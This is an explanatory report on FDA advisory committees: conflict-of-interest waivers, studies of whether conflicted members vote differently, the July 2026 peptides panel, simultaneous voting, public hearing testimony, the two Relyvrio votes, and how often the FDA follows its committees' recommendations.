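Suppose Dr. Ortiz, a rheumatologist, is due to vote on Alder's gout tablet on May 12, 2027. Another company, Birch, sells a rival gout drug. Ortiz reports four interests.

| Interest | Financial conflict under section 208? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 in a diversified mutual fund | No | Regulations exempt it |
| Her husband's $30,000 of Birch shares | Yes | A spouse's interests count, and approval of Alder's tablet would probably hurt Birch |
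| $9,000 from Alder for consulting that ended in September 2026 | No | The work is over and Alder has paid her, though this raises an appearance issue |
| Her sister's $80,000 of Alder shares | No | The statute does not count siblings, though this may raise an appearance issue |

Ortiz's husband could sell the Birch shares, which would end the financial conflict. If he keeps them, she needs a waiver. Ortiz has run several gout trials, and the FDA cannot find another expert with similar experience who is free that day. Officials could reasonably conclude that the committee's need for her outweighs a $30,000 interest. If the shares had been worth $55,000, officials following the 2008 guidance probably would not have weighed her expertise against the conflict at all.

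The FDA would have to post the waiver by April 27 and name Birch in it. It would decide separately whether Ortiz's work for Alder and her sister's shares made her seem biased. If it authorized her to take part anyway, it would not post that authorization. The public would learn about an investment that gives Ortiz a reason to vote against Alder, but the posted waiver would not mention that she had worked for Alder eight months earlier.

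### Do members with conflicts vote differently?

In 2005 a committee considered three COX-2 painkillers, including Vioxx, which had left the market the year before. The committee voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The ten advisers with ties to the manufacturers voted nine to one in favor of each drug. Without their votes, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

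The painkiller votes do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a researcher who already thinks well of a drug is more likely to work with its maker. The meeting is also a poor guide to what usually happens, because it became well known for its striking results.

Lurie and colleagues took a broader sample, recording every conflict disclosed in the transcripts of the 221 meetings. At least one standing or temporary member declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Standing members recused themselves in only about 1% of their appearances. Of the standing members' conflicts, 22% were with the sponsor.

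To analyze votes, the researchers chose one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings on specific products. They excluded unanimous votes and compared how members with and without conflicts voted at the same meeting. A relative risk above 1 means members with conflicts were more likely to favor the drug.

| Type of conflict | Meetings compared | Relative risk of a favorable vote | 95% confidence interval |
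|---|---|---|---|
| With the sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| With a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| With either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

Oddly, members paid by a competitor were more likely to support the drug under review. A second method gave the same result. The researchers simulated 100,000 sets of votes in which members with conflicts were as likely to vote yes as their colleagues at the same meeting. Members with ties to competitors cast an average of 29.5 favorable votes in the simulations, compared with 36 in the actual meetings.

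Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a generally favorable attitude to drug companies. The FDA may also have screened out people with the worst ties to the sponsor, and 11 meetings are too few to show much.

The effect was small. A relative risk of 1.10 means that if half of the members without conflicts voted yes, 55% of those with conflicts would. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favorable at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but it would not have changed the outcome at any of them. The paper's statement that each person with a conflict made the meeting 10% more likely to favor the drug misinterprets the relative risk, which compares individual votes.

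### Ties to one company or to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. The study separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

It reports odds ratios, which are hard to read, so the last column converts them into percentages for a hypothetical question on which 60% of members with no ties vote for the sponsor.

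| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

For the third row, 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.49 gives about 2.24 to 1, or 69%.

Members with several clients may depend less on any one of them, and the sponsor's loss may benefit another company that pays them. This is plausible, but the difference between 1.16 and 1.49 is modest and doesn't show that ties to several companies are harmless. The result for advisory boards is much stronger, but it has the same problem as the painkiller votes, since companies presumably invite people who like their products.

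Pham-Kanter's finding about sponsors does not really contradict the earlier study by Lurie and colleagues, which had only 11 usable meetings for that comparison and did not separate exclusive ties from shared ones.

### Payments after the vote

The FDA's form covers present and past ties and prospective employers, but companies can also pay an adviser later. For a 2018 article in *Science*, the reporter Charles Piller looked for such payments to 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014. He used the federal Open Payments database, which lists what drug and device companies pay doctors.

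Between 2013 and 2016, 40 of the 107 physicians received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had reviewed or from competitors. Twenty-six received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million. Some of this was research money that went to a hospital or university, so not all of it was personal income.

The investigation could not show that anyone voted for a drug hoping for a reward. Many of these physicians would probably have received industry money even if they had never joined a committee, because companies and the FDA both want to recruit leading specialists. A better test would compare them with equally prominent specialists who had not served, or compare advisers who voted yes with those who voted no.

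*Science* also checked the disclosures in journal articles by the 17 physicians who later received the highest payments. Eleven had acknowledged support from a competitor at about the time of their committee service, and five of those had also acknowledged support from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had not publicly noted any of these ties and had issued no waivers. Some of the physicians may have told the agency, which may have decided that the ties didn't matter. Outsiders cannot check, because the forms are confidential.

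Financial ties have also been a problem on device panels. Ten doctors on a panel that reviewed an Abbott heart device had received payments from the company or done research it funded, according to KFF Health News' *Ten Doctors on FDA Panel Reviewing Abbott Heart Device Had Financial Ties*. One had received almost $200,000. The FDA had not disclosed the ties, although they were in a public federal database. The agency could at least search that database before each meeting and ask members about any differences from their disclosure forms.

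### Patient and consumer representatives

Patient and consumer representatives seldom take money directly from drug companies, but the groups they work with often do. Kanter (who wrote the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz looked up the organizations in which representatives were active during the year of each meeting, then searched those groups' annual reports and websites for drug company donors.

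At 38% of the 234 meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug company funding. At 10.7% of meetings, a representative's group had received money from the sponsor of the product under review. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers assumed a group had no such donors if they could not find its donor list.

Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. Form FDA 3410 may be part of the reason. Its section on appearance issues is headed "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. The instructions give examples that suit researchers and do not mention advocacy groups.

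Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. A patient group may favor approval because its members are desperate for a treatment, regardless of who funds the group. But the figures show that the FDA screens least closely for the kind of tie that its nonscientific members are most likely to have.

### Excluding conflicts or losing expertise

Defenders of experts with conflicts of interest argue that in some fields almost everyone with the right knowledge has worked with industry. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist and one of the 17 highest-paid physicians in the *Science* investigation, said an experienced adviser was probably better than "a bunch of unconflicted high school students" and that later payments had not influenced his vote. David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, wanted a more open review of conflicts but warned that the agency still needs the few specialists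 with detailed experience.

*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a study of drug committee votes, supports this side. It found little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, and stronger evidence that their expertise and links to advocacy groups affected their votes. The average expertise of members dropped sharply after a law in effect excluded those with financial conflicts.

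Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of 16 committees had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, which suggests that the FDA could lower the rates on other committees by searching harder for advisers without conflicts. They wanted to exclude anyone with a large conflict. Some ethicists made a similar argument from the *Science* figures. Of 118 advisers, including 11 federal scientists who had served on the same panels, 47 took less than $800 from industry afterward.

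Both sides can be right about different fields. Arthritis is common and has many specialists, while a rare childhood disease may have only a few, most of whom have worked on the same company's trial. Even if the average conflict rate is low, the FDA may not be able to replace every conflicted expert. Committees also did not necessarily give worse advice when their average expertise fell.

The case for exclusion is strongest for people who advise the sponsor and none of its competitors. Pham-Kanter found the largest difference in votes among this group, and only about a fifth of members' conflicts in the earlier study involved the sponsor, so strictly excluding these people would leave most specialists available. The rule should not let them avoid exclusion by taking money from a second company. An excluded specialist could still present evidence and answer questions without voting, but the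 FDA would need to publish that person's ties too. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA's invited guest speakers did not have to disclose any ties.

A committee member's strong prior conviction about the question can also be a source of bias. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on how the FDA should protect its committees, discusses this "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. A scientist who has spent a career defending a theory may be harder to persuade than one who once received a consulting fee, and no disclosure form would show that bias.

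### The peptides panel of July 2026

Disputes over conflicts of interest usually concern academics who also work with companies. But at an FDA meeting in July 2026, several voting members made their living from the kind of product under review.

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved drugs, but wellness clinics and websites sell unapproved ones with promises of faster healing, more muscle or a younger appearance. The Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee advises the FDA on which ingredients pharmacies may use when they mix a drug for an individual patient. If the agency puts an ingredient on its 503A bulks list, pharmacies can use it without the trials a manufacturer needs for approval.

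According to Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, the FDA in effect barred pharmacies in 2023 from compounding more than a dozen peptides because of possible safety risks. Earlier versions of the committee, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against a series of peptides. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wanted to make them easier to get.

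#### The members

The FDA posted the list of participants on June 29. More than half a dozen of them ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies that specialize in peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026), an Associated Press story. Haleem Mohammed ran Florida clinics that sell peptide injections. Gabriel Alizaidy charged $500 for peptide and hormone consultations and used Instagram and TikTok to promote BPC-157, one of the seven peptides on the agenda. Bobby Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator, worked as a pharmacist at his family's compounding business.

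The FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2026) listed Alizaidy as scientific director of Maximus Health and another voting member as the founder of Aether Medicine, but it did not include what those companies sold.

Peter Lurie, by then president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said that a "reputable" panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the vote, HealthDay reported. MedEsthetics' *FDA Raises Conflict of Interest Questions on Peptide Advisory Panel* (2026) cites a July 17 *Washington Post* report that FDA staff had also raised questions about possible significant commercial conflicts among the new members. In the week of the meeting, the FDA added several experts to the 20-member panel, including academics with no industry ties, but at least seven members with such ties remained, Fortune (2026) reported.

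Federal ethics regulations may explain how some of them could vote. Outside advisers may take part in a decision that affects a whole class of businesses, including their own employer, as long as it has no special effect on that employer. A rule on what every compounding pharmacy may use could qualify. But the exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so someone who owned a clinic would need a waiver or another exemption. Makary's directive would not have barred advisers with ties to clinics or telehealth companies if officials did not consider those businesses FDA-regulated in the way a drugmaker is.

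#### The staff's documents

FDA scientists opposed adding any of the seven peptides to the list. In the briefing documents on BPC-157 and KPV, they wrote that the evaluation criteria "weigh against" both.

The proposed use for BPC-157 was ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease that already has approved treatments. Staff found only one trial of whether it worked, reported in a meeting abstract. Its 46 participants received the peptide as an enema, whereas the products on sale are typically injections. Staff found no human studies of KPV, which supporters proposed for wounds and inflammation. They also warned that the peptides could vary from batch to batch and might set off harmful immune reactions.

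#### The votes

The committee recommended BPC-157 and KPV on July 23, each by a vote of eight to six with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. By the end of the next day it had also backed TB-500, MOTS-c, epitalon and semax, for a total of six of the seven peptides. ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides* (2026) reported that it rejected emideltide, for which the evidence was one patient with narcolepsy and two small, uncontrolled studies of opioid withdrawal. Those studies gave the drug intravenously, while its supporters proposed giving it under the skin.

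Semuels reported that the eight votes in favor of BPC-157 came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, which stood to gain from wider use. Without three of those votes, the peptide would have lost six to five. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, by contrast, removing conflicted members would not have changed any outcome.

Members who voted yes argued that, whatever the trials showed, a pharmacy that tests its ingredients would be safer than the existing market. People were already buying peptides labeled as research chemicals, with no doctor involved and no guarantee of what was in the vial. Mohammed said he worried that a no vote would push patients toward that market and do more harm.

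This is a serious argument, but it needs evidence that legal sales would replace illegal ones rather than add to them. It also has no bearing on whether a peptide works. Elizabeth Rebello, a committee member from the MD Anderson Cancer Center, worried that the panel was responding to "a market-induced demand" rather than to solid science. A member whose company sells peptides may sincerely believe the harm argument but is badly placed to judge it for everyone else.

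#### What happened next

The FDA would normally have to propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version before adding the peptides to the list. But in late October 2026, Kennedy's department announced that it did not intend to take action against licensed pharmacies and physicians who compounded the peptides while the FDA worked on a rule. The policy covers the six that the committee had backed and has no end date, according to NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), a notice from a pharmacists' trade association.

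Kennedy signed the notice. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) cites the committee's meetings, along with data on how many people use peptides, as evidence of "significant interest" in them. It does not claim that the committee found the peptides safe or effective. The department called the policy a draft and allowed two weeks for comments. It said it might reconsider if a safety or quality problem emerged, and that the FDA might later propose adding some or all of the six peptides to the list.

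## How the committee deliberates and votes in public

An FDA committee usually spends a full day on a product, and its members listen for most of it. The schedule below comes from the draft agenda for FDA's *79th Meeting of the Cellular, Tissue, and Gene Therapies Advisory Committee* (2026), the July 30 meeting on Replimune's melanoma treatment.

| Start | Part of the meeting | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
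| 9:30 | Roll call, conflict-of-interest statement and welcome | 20 |
| 9:50 | FDA introduction, with 5 minutes for questions | 20 |
| 10:10 | Replimune's presentation, with 15 minutes for questions | 70 |
| 11:20 | Lunch | 45 |
| 12:05 | Open public hearing | 90 |
| 1:35 | Break | 30 |
| 2:05 | FDA reviewers' presentation, with 15 minutes for questions | 70 |
| 3:15 | Committee discussion and vote | 90 |
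| 4:45 | Closing remarks | 5 |

At many meetings, FDA reviewers present before the open public hearing, so public speakers can respond to their presentations. At the Replimune meeting, the public spoke first and could respond only to the reviewers' written document.

Members had 35 minutes to question the two sides and 90 minutes to talk among themselves and vote. Aaron Kesselheim, who resigned from a committee over the aducanumab decision, wants shorter company presentations because the briefing documents already describe the data, according to *Stakeholders disagree over how to reform FDA's advisory committee system* (Al-Faruque, 2024). Shorter presentations would give members more time for discussion, but those who only skim the documents probably depend on the presentations.

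After the discussion, the chair reads the voting question aloud and asks whether anyone is unsure what it means. Members vote yes or no, or abstain. An FDA official reads out the totals, and then each member states their vote for the record and can explain it.

### The voting question

FDA staff choose the questions. The usual ones are whether the product is safe, whether it is effective and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to AgencyIQ's *What we heard at FDA's listening session on advisory committee processes*.

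The FDA's choice of voting question can decide the result. Suppose every member of the committee on Alder's gout tablet thinks that the drug works but that its kidney side effects are too dangerous. The committee will vote yes unanimously if the FDA asks whether the trials show that the tablet is effective, and no unanimously if it asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In the deramiocel case, the FDA asked only about heart disease, where Capricor's evidence was weaker.

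FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that voting questions have few qualifiers, avoid double negatives and not lead members toward an answer. The briefing package should include the questions if possible. A chair who wants a vote on something else can propose a question, but should first check with FDA officials that it fits the announced topic and does not affect the conflict-of-interest screening.

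### Why members vote at the same time

Until 2007, members voted aloud one after another and gave their reasons. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, which it formally recommended in its 2008 guidance. Members may raise their hands, hold up cards or fill in ballots, as long as they all do so at the same time. The ballots are not secret, because the FDA wants the public to know each expert's opinion.

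The FDA worried that in a sequential vote, later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without realizing it. A comment made partway through could also change how the remaining members understood the question.

In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) used the switch from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how often members had followed one another when voting on new drugs. They estimated that about half of panelists were willing to vote against their own judgment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only about 9% of sequential votes actually did so, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with a member's own view or were too divided to follow. On a 12-member committee, that is about one vote per question, which can change the outcome only when the result is close.

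*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, suggests that the switch had a larger effect on the discussion before the vote. The study used transcripts and minutes from 563 meetings on drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote under the old system and 26% under the new one. After the switch, discussions also covered more varied topics, and members shared speaking time more evenly and directed more of their questions to each other. When the researchers accounted for the variety of topics, the remaining effect of the voting method fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

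Committee members who cannot hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own may have a stronger reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues know. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) built a statistical model from meeting transcripts and found that deliberation makes committees significantly more accurate.

The *Management Science* study also found that drugs recommended under simultaneous voting were less likely to be withdrawn from the market later or to receive a boxed warning. This is weaker evidence that the new method improved decisions. Congress changed the conflict-of-interest rules in the same year, and any such comparison has to correct for the shorter time that drugs from later meetings have had for problems to emerge. The measure also misses effective drugs that a committee wrongly opposed.

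### Who speaks at the open public hearing

Most members of the public who testify want the FDA to approve the drug. For a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Leah Rand of Harvard Medical School and her colleagues read the records of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 at which drug committees voted on new drugs or new uses. Members of the public spoke at 155 of the meetings, where 1,217 people gave 1,481 testimonies. HealthDay (2025) reported that 82% of the testimonies supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% were neutral.

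| Speakers | Share of testimonies | Position on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and family members | 48% | 99% in favor among those with experience of the drug |
| Clinicians | 21% | About 87% in favor |
| Public health advocates | 13% | 72% opposed |
| Patient advocates | 10% | More than 60% in favor |

The public health advocates came from organizations that do not represent a single disease, such as Public Citizen and the National Center for Health Research. The study's percentages imply that they gave more than three-quarters of the testimony against approval. Without a few such groups, many committees would hear almost no public opposition.

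Most of these speakers had taken the drug in a clinical trial, and people who felt better have more reason to testify than people who dropped out because of side effects. The 99% figure therefore does not mean that nearly everyone who takes these drugs benefits. Rand said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025) that patients with bad experiences may be missing from the hearings.

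Speakers disclosed a conflict of interest in 43% of cases. Those who did were 11% more likely to support approval than those who did not, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*. Given the overall level of support, that works out to roughly 87% support among speakers who disclosed a conflict and 78% among those who did not, an odds ratio of just under 2. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed earlier research and reported odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for speakers with financial conflicts.

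Many of these conflicts are modest. Among patients and relatives, 44% disclosed one, and in most cases the sponsor had paid for their travel. Few patients can afford a weekday trip to suburban Maryland, so if this support were banned, the committee would probably hear from fewer patients and get no better balance. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it, and Rand's team did not check what speakers said about them. The researchers recommend mandatory disclosure, which would at least let committee members see who had paid for each speaker.

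Nobody knows how much the testimony affects votes, and the study could not measure it. Kesselheim has asked the FDA for guidance on how members should weigh patients' accounts against trial data. Russ Paulsen of the patient group UsAgainstAlzheimer's objects that speakers tell their stories in a separate part of the meeting, with no chance of a dialogue.

### Should committees vote at all?

In February 2023, FDA Commissioner Califf said the purpose of an advisory committee was "not to produce gladiator votes," RAPS reported. He wanted members to have more time for discussion and thought full-time civil servants should decide whether to approve a drug. He also thought votes invited people to say the FDA disagreed with its advisers. In January 2024, he said that most meetings did not need a vote, but that in some a vote was "crucial and helpful," according to BioSpace's *FDA Commissioner Says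 Adcomm Reform, Funding and AI on Agency's Agenda*.

Two of his senior officials publicly disagreed the next month (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). Peter Stein, who ran the office that reviews new drugs, said a vote makes members explain why they voted yes or no. Pazdur, the head of the cancer center, said companies hear what they want to hear in meetings with reviewers, but a vote is clear.

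More than 50 people spoke at the FDA's June 13, 2024, listening session on its advisory committees. Sue Peschin, who leads the Alliance for Aging Research, argued that members should not vote on approval or on whether a product is safe and effective. She said a negative vote puts political pressure on the FDA to defend itself. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen replied that without a vote, the agency or the company could more easily "spin the discussion as they wish." He also argued that the FDA is more likely to explain its decision publicly when it goes against a vote.

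Committee members strongly favor voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members in 2024, and 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. In a 3D Communications survey of more than 400, 95% wanted to keep votes on benefits and risks. Members may overvalue their own votes, but Kesselheim said that having to vote helped him clarify his views after a day of conversation.

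Steinbrook has the better argument. Califf was right that a tally gives little information about why experts disagree, but the members' explanations provide that, and the FDA can keep them without dropping the vote. The pressure that worries Peschin is also part of the benefit, since an agency with good reasons for its decision can publish them. Several participants in the listening session asked the FDA to publish its reasons, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees*. A vote's usefulness still depends on the question, as the FDA showed in 2022 when it asked nearly the same committee about the same drug twice.

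### Relyvrio: two meetings, two answers

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS, destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Patients gradually lose the ability to walk, speak and swallow, and they typically live about two years after diagnosis. Amylyx Pharmaceuticals combined two existing compounds into a treatment called AMX0035, which it later sold as Relyvrio.

The main evidence was CENTAUR, a trial in 137 patients. Patients on the drug lost physical function more slowly than those on placebo, and the difference was statistically significant. All patients could then take the drug in an extension of the trial. Amylyx calculated that median survival was 4.8 months longer for patients who had started on the drug than for those who had started on placebo. FDA reviewers accepted the main result but did not find it highly persuasive, and they doubted that the drug had caused the difference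 in survival. Amylyx was already running a much larger trial, PHOENIX.

On March 30, 2022, the FDA asked its neurology committee whether the data "establish a conclusion" that the drug was effective. Four members voted yes and six voted no. According to the FDA transcript, opponents cited the small trial, missing data and problems with randomization. Dean Follmann, who voted yes, said he read the wording as requiring less than "substantial evidence," the legal standard.

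Amylyx then submitted more survival analyses, along with laboratory results from a study in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA extended its review and reconvened the committee on September 7. Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, opened the meeting by explaining how the decision might look once PHOENIX had finished.

| Decision in 2022 | If PHOENIX succeeds | If PHOENIX fails |
|---|---|---|
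| Approve | Patients get an effective drug early | Patients take an ineffective drug until it leaves the market |
| Reject | Patients wait for an effective drug, probably until 2025 | Patients avoid an ineffective drug |

The FDA could correct a mistaken rejection by approving the drug later, but to correct a mistaken approval it would have to use its legal power to withdraw the drug, unless the company withdrew it voluntarily. Dunn therefore called on Amylyx's two chief executives to tell the committee whether they would take the drug off the market if PHOENIX failed. Before the company began its presentation, one of them, Justin Klee, said Amylyx would "do what is right for patients, which includes voluntarily removing the product" from the market.

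The FDA had also changed the voting question. It now asked whether the evidence was "sufficient to support approval," and told members they could consider the seriousness of ALS, the need for treatments and the ongoing PHOENIX trial. Caleb Alexander, a committee member who had voted no in March, asked whether this meant substantial evidence of effectiveness. Teresa Buracchio, the head of the review division, said it did. Dunn then said, "we certainly are asking a different question here," and explained that only regulators could decide whether the legal standard had been met. The committee voted minutes later without resolving the difference.

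The committee voted seven to two in favor. All nine voters had also taken part in March, and four of them changed their votes from no to yes. The FDA transcript of the second meeting records their reasons.

| Member | Main reasons for voting no in March | Main reasons for voting yes in September |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Traynor | FDA concerns about the trial; PHOENIX would give the answer | Supportive new data; the company's promise; the harm of a three-year delay |
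| Liana Apostolova | Weak data; some patients might have taken another new drug | Reassuring new evidence; the severity of ALS |
| Robert Alexander | Small trial, missing data and a modest effect | More evidence that patients lived longer |
| Thomas Montine, the chair | The single trial was not persuasive enough | FDA officials' account of the standard; the need for treatments; testimony from patients and doctors |

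The members' explanations matter because the tally alone suggests that the new data convinced the committee. Two of the four members relied mainly on the data, while Montine emphasized the FDA's explanation of how to judge the data. Follmann, who voted yes both times, thought the two meetings had offered about the same amount of evidence. Nobody knows how the committee would have voted if the FDA had kept its March question.

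The September meeting also supports Steinbrook's point about votes. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory* (2022) reports that, in the discussion, some members found the evidence mildly to moderately persuasive and others found it less compelling. A reader could not have guessed from that summary alone that seven of the nine would support approval.

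### What public questioning obtained

The FDA approved Relyvrio on September 29, 2022, while acknowledging a "degree of residual uncertainty" (Pink Sheet, *Regulatory Flexibility*, 2022). On March 8, 2024, Amylyx (2024) announced that the 664-participant PHOENIX trial had missed its main goal and all its secondary ones. The p-value for the main outcome was 0.667 (Alzforum, *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS*), so the trial gave no sign that the drug slowed ALS.

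Klee's promise was somewhat ambiguous, and at first the company said only that its plans might include withdrawal. On April 4 it began withdrawing the drug in the United States and Canada. Amylyx (2024) said that new patients could no longer get the drug, but existing patients could continue free of charge.

Amylyx made no promise about the US market until Dunn asked for one in front of about 1,500 online viewers, although it could have put one in the briefing package. Patients, doctors and investors could then all hold the company to Klee's answer. Pink Sheet later described the pledge as a backstop to the approval. The company might have withdrawn the drug anyway, since few doctors would have wanted to prescribe it after such a clear failure, but the promise spared the FDA a potentially long legal process. Caleb Alexander had warned the committee that the agency was underestimating how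 hard it would be to remove the drug by force.

The transcript shows that Dunn requested the pledge, although Alzforum reported that the committee had extracted it. An FDA official could have asked for it privately, but because Dunn asked in public, the answer became part of the evidence on which members voted. Traynor cited it in explaining why he had changed his mind.

A member's question could also draw out an explanation that someone reading the two sides' separate documents might have had to work out alone. In March, Caleb Alexander asked both sides whether patients who took the drug for longer also lived longer. Amylyx showed a slide indicating that they did. Emily Freilich, an FDA reviewer, replied that many patients had stopped the drug because their disease was getting worse, so those who stayed on it would be expected to live longer even if the drug did nothing.

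A company can also avoid a question. Kenneth Fischbeck, who voted no both times, said that he had asked in March what the drug would cost and that the chief executive had not answered. In September, Traynor wondered whether Amylyx would set a price high enough to recover its money before PHOENIX finished. Dunn told the committee that the FDA does not consider cost when it assesses evidence.

Fischbeck thought the committee was in effect deciding whether Amylyx could charge for the drug before the larger trial was over. He argued that patients could have received it free through an expanded access program, but Mark Weston, the patient representative, pointed out that many clinics could not afford to run one. Pharmaceutical Executive (2024) reported that after the withdrawal, Public Citizen said patients and insurers had needlessly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Relyvrio. Klee had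 promised to remove the drug from the market but made no commitment about the money the company would earn before then.

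## When the FDA decides against its committee

The FDA followed the committee's second vote on Relyvrio, as it follows most votes. Researchers' estimates of how often it agreed with votes held from 2008 to 2021 range from 78% to 88%, depending on which votes they counted and how long they gave the agency to act. An earlier study, which Daval and colleagues cite, found 72% agreement on new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

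### How often the FDA agrees

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found the 78% agreement rate in a study of 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reported that the FDA went against the committee after the other 22%. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 85% agreement in a later period. Daval and colleagues calculated the rate one year after each vote and again in November 2022.

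| Study | Meetings held | Meetings compared | When the researchers checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Schwartz and Ross | 2008–2015 | 376 | One year after the vote | 78% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | One year after the vote | 85% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs only | 2010–2021 | 215 | One year after the vote | 86% |
| Daval and colleagues, all types of vote | 2010–2021 | 298 | November 2022 | 88% |

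The studies' agreement rates differ partly because of small choices in method. Chaudhry and colleagues counted three tied votes as disagreements, and without those votes their rate would also be 88%. Votes on safety measures, such as a new warning, lowered Zhang and colleagues' rate. The FDA went against the committee at 13 of the 27 meetings with such votes, in 12 cases by not taking a safety step within a year. Daval and colleagues found only 3 disagreements in 26 safety votes.

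The waiting time affects the agreement rate more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the FDA did not approve 48 new products within a year of a favorable vote, but later approved 29 of them. Counting those 29 as agreements would raise the rate from 78% to about 86%. The true increase is smaller, because a longer wait would also reveal some approvals after negative votes, which count as disagreements.

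### Why a late approval may not be an overruling

The length of follow-up also affects whether the FDA or its advisers look more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 75% of disagreements. Daval and colleagues' totals as of November 2022 seem to show the opposite, with 20 new drugs approved after a negative vote and only 5 still unapproved after a positive one. With only one year of follow-up, the balance was different.

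| Vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, 22 drugs with a favorable vote were still waiting, and the FDA had approved 8 with an unfavorable one. At that point the agency was about equally likely to follow either kind of vote. The gap opened later, as companies came back with new data or the FDA changed its mind. (The totals differ between columns because the researchers dropped eight votes that a later committee meeting had replaced.)

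At least 12 of the 20 approvals after a negative vote therefore came more than a year later. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. A company can finish another trial in two years, and the committee might well have voted for the drug if it had seen the results.

A count of committee votes and final outcomes can't show whether the FDA overruled a committee or waited as advised before approving a drug. One committee advised the FDA to defer a new use of pembrolizumab, in breast cancer, until a trial had finished. The FDA waited for the results and then approved it. Another committee voted eight to five to delay selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, until trial results were available, and the FDA approved it without them. Only the selinexor decision was clearly an overruling. Vinay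 Prasad, then an academic, criticized it, pointing to an 8.9% rate of fatal side effects attributed to the drug.

The FDA could remove the doubt by asking a committee to look at the new evidence, but it rarely does. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs that went back for a second vote on approval. Six had lost the first vote and won the second, and the FDA approved all eight.

Other researchers have read a motive into these numbers. Genevieve Kanter wrote in a commentary that the FDA "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs" (quoted in Craven 2023, *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*). The one-year figures don't support that, since the FDA was at that point as likely to follow a negative recommendation as a positive one. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, interprets the same study as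 evidence that the agency avoids second meetings to escape scrutiny. Daval and colleagues showed that second meetings were rare but had no evidence about why.

### Three disagreements in 2025

In 2025 the FDA went against its committees in three of seven cases, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to Jefferies figures published by BioSpace. It approved Zusduri and Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, from the Japanese company Seikagaku, after a positive one.

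Seven decisions are too few to establish that the rate of disagreement changed. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, the FDA would have had about a 9% chance of disagreeing at least three times in seven. A 95% confidence interval for the 2025 rate is roughly 10% to 82%.

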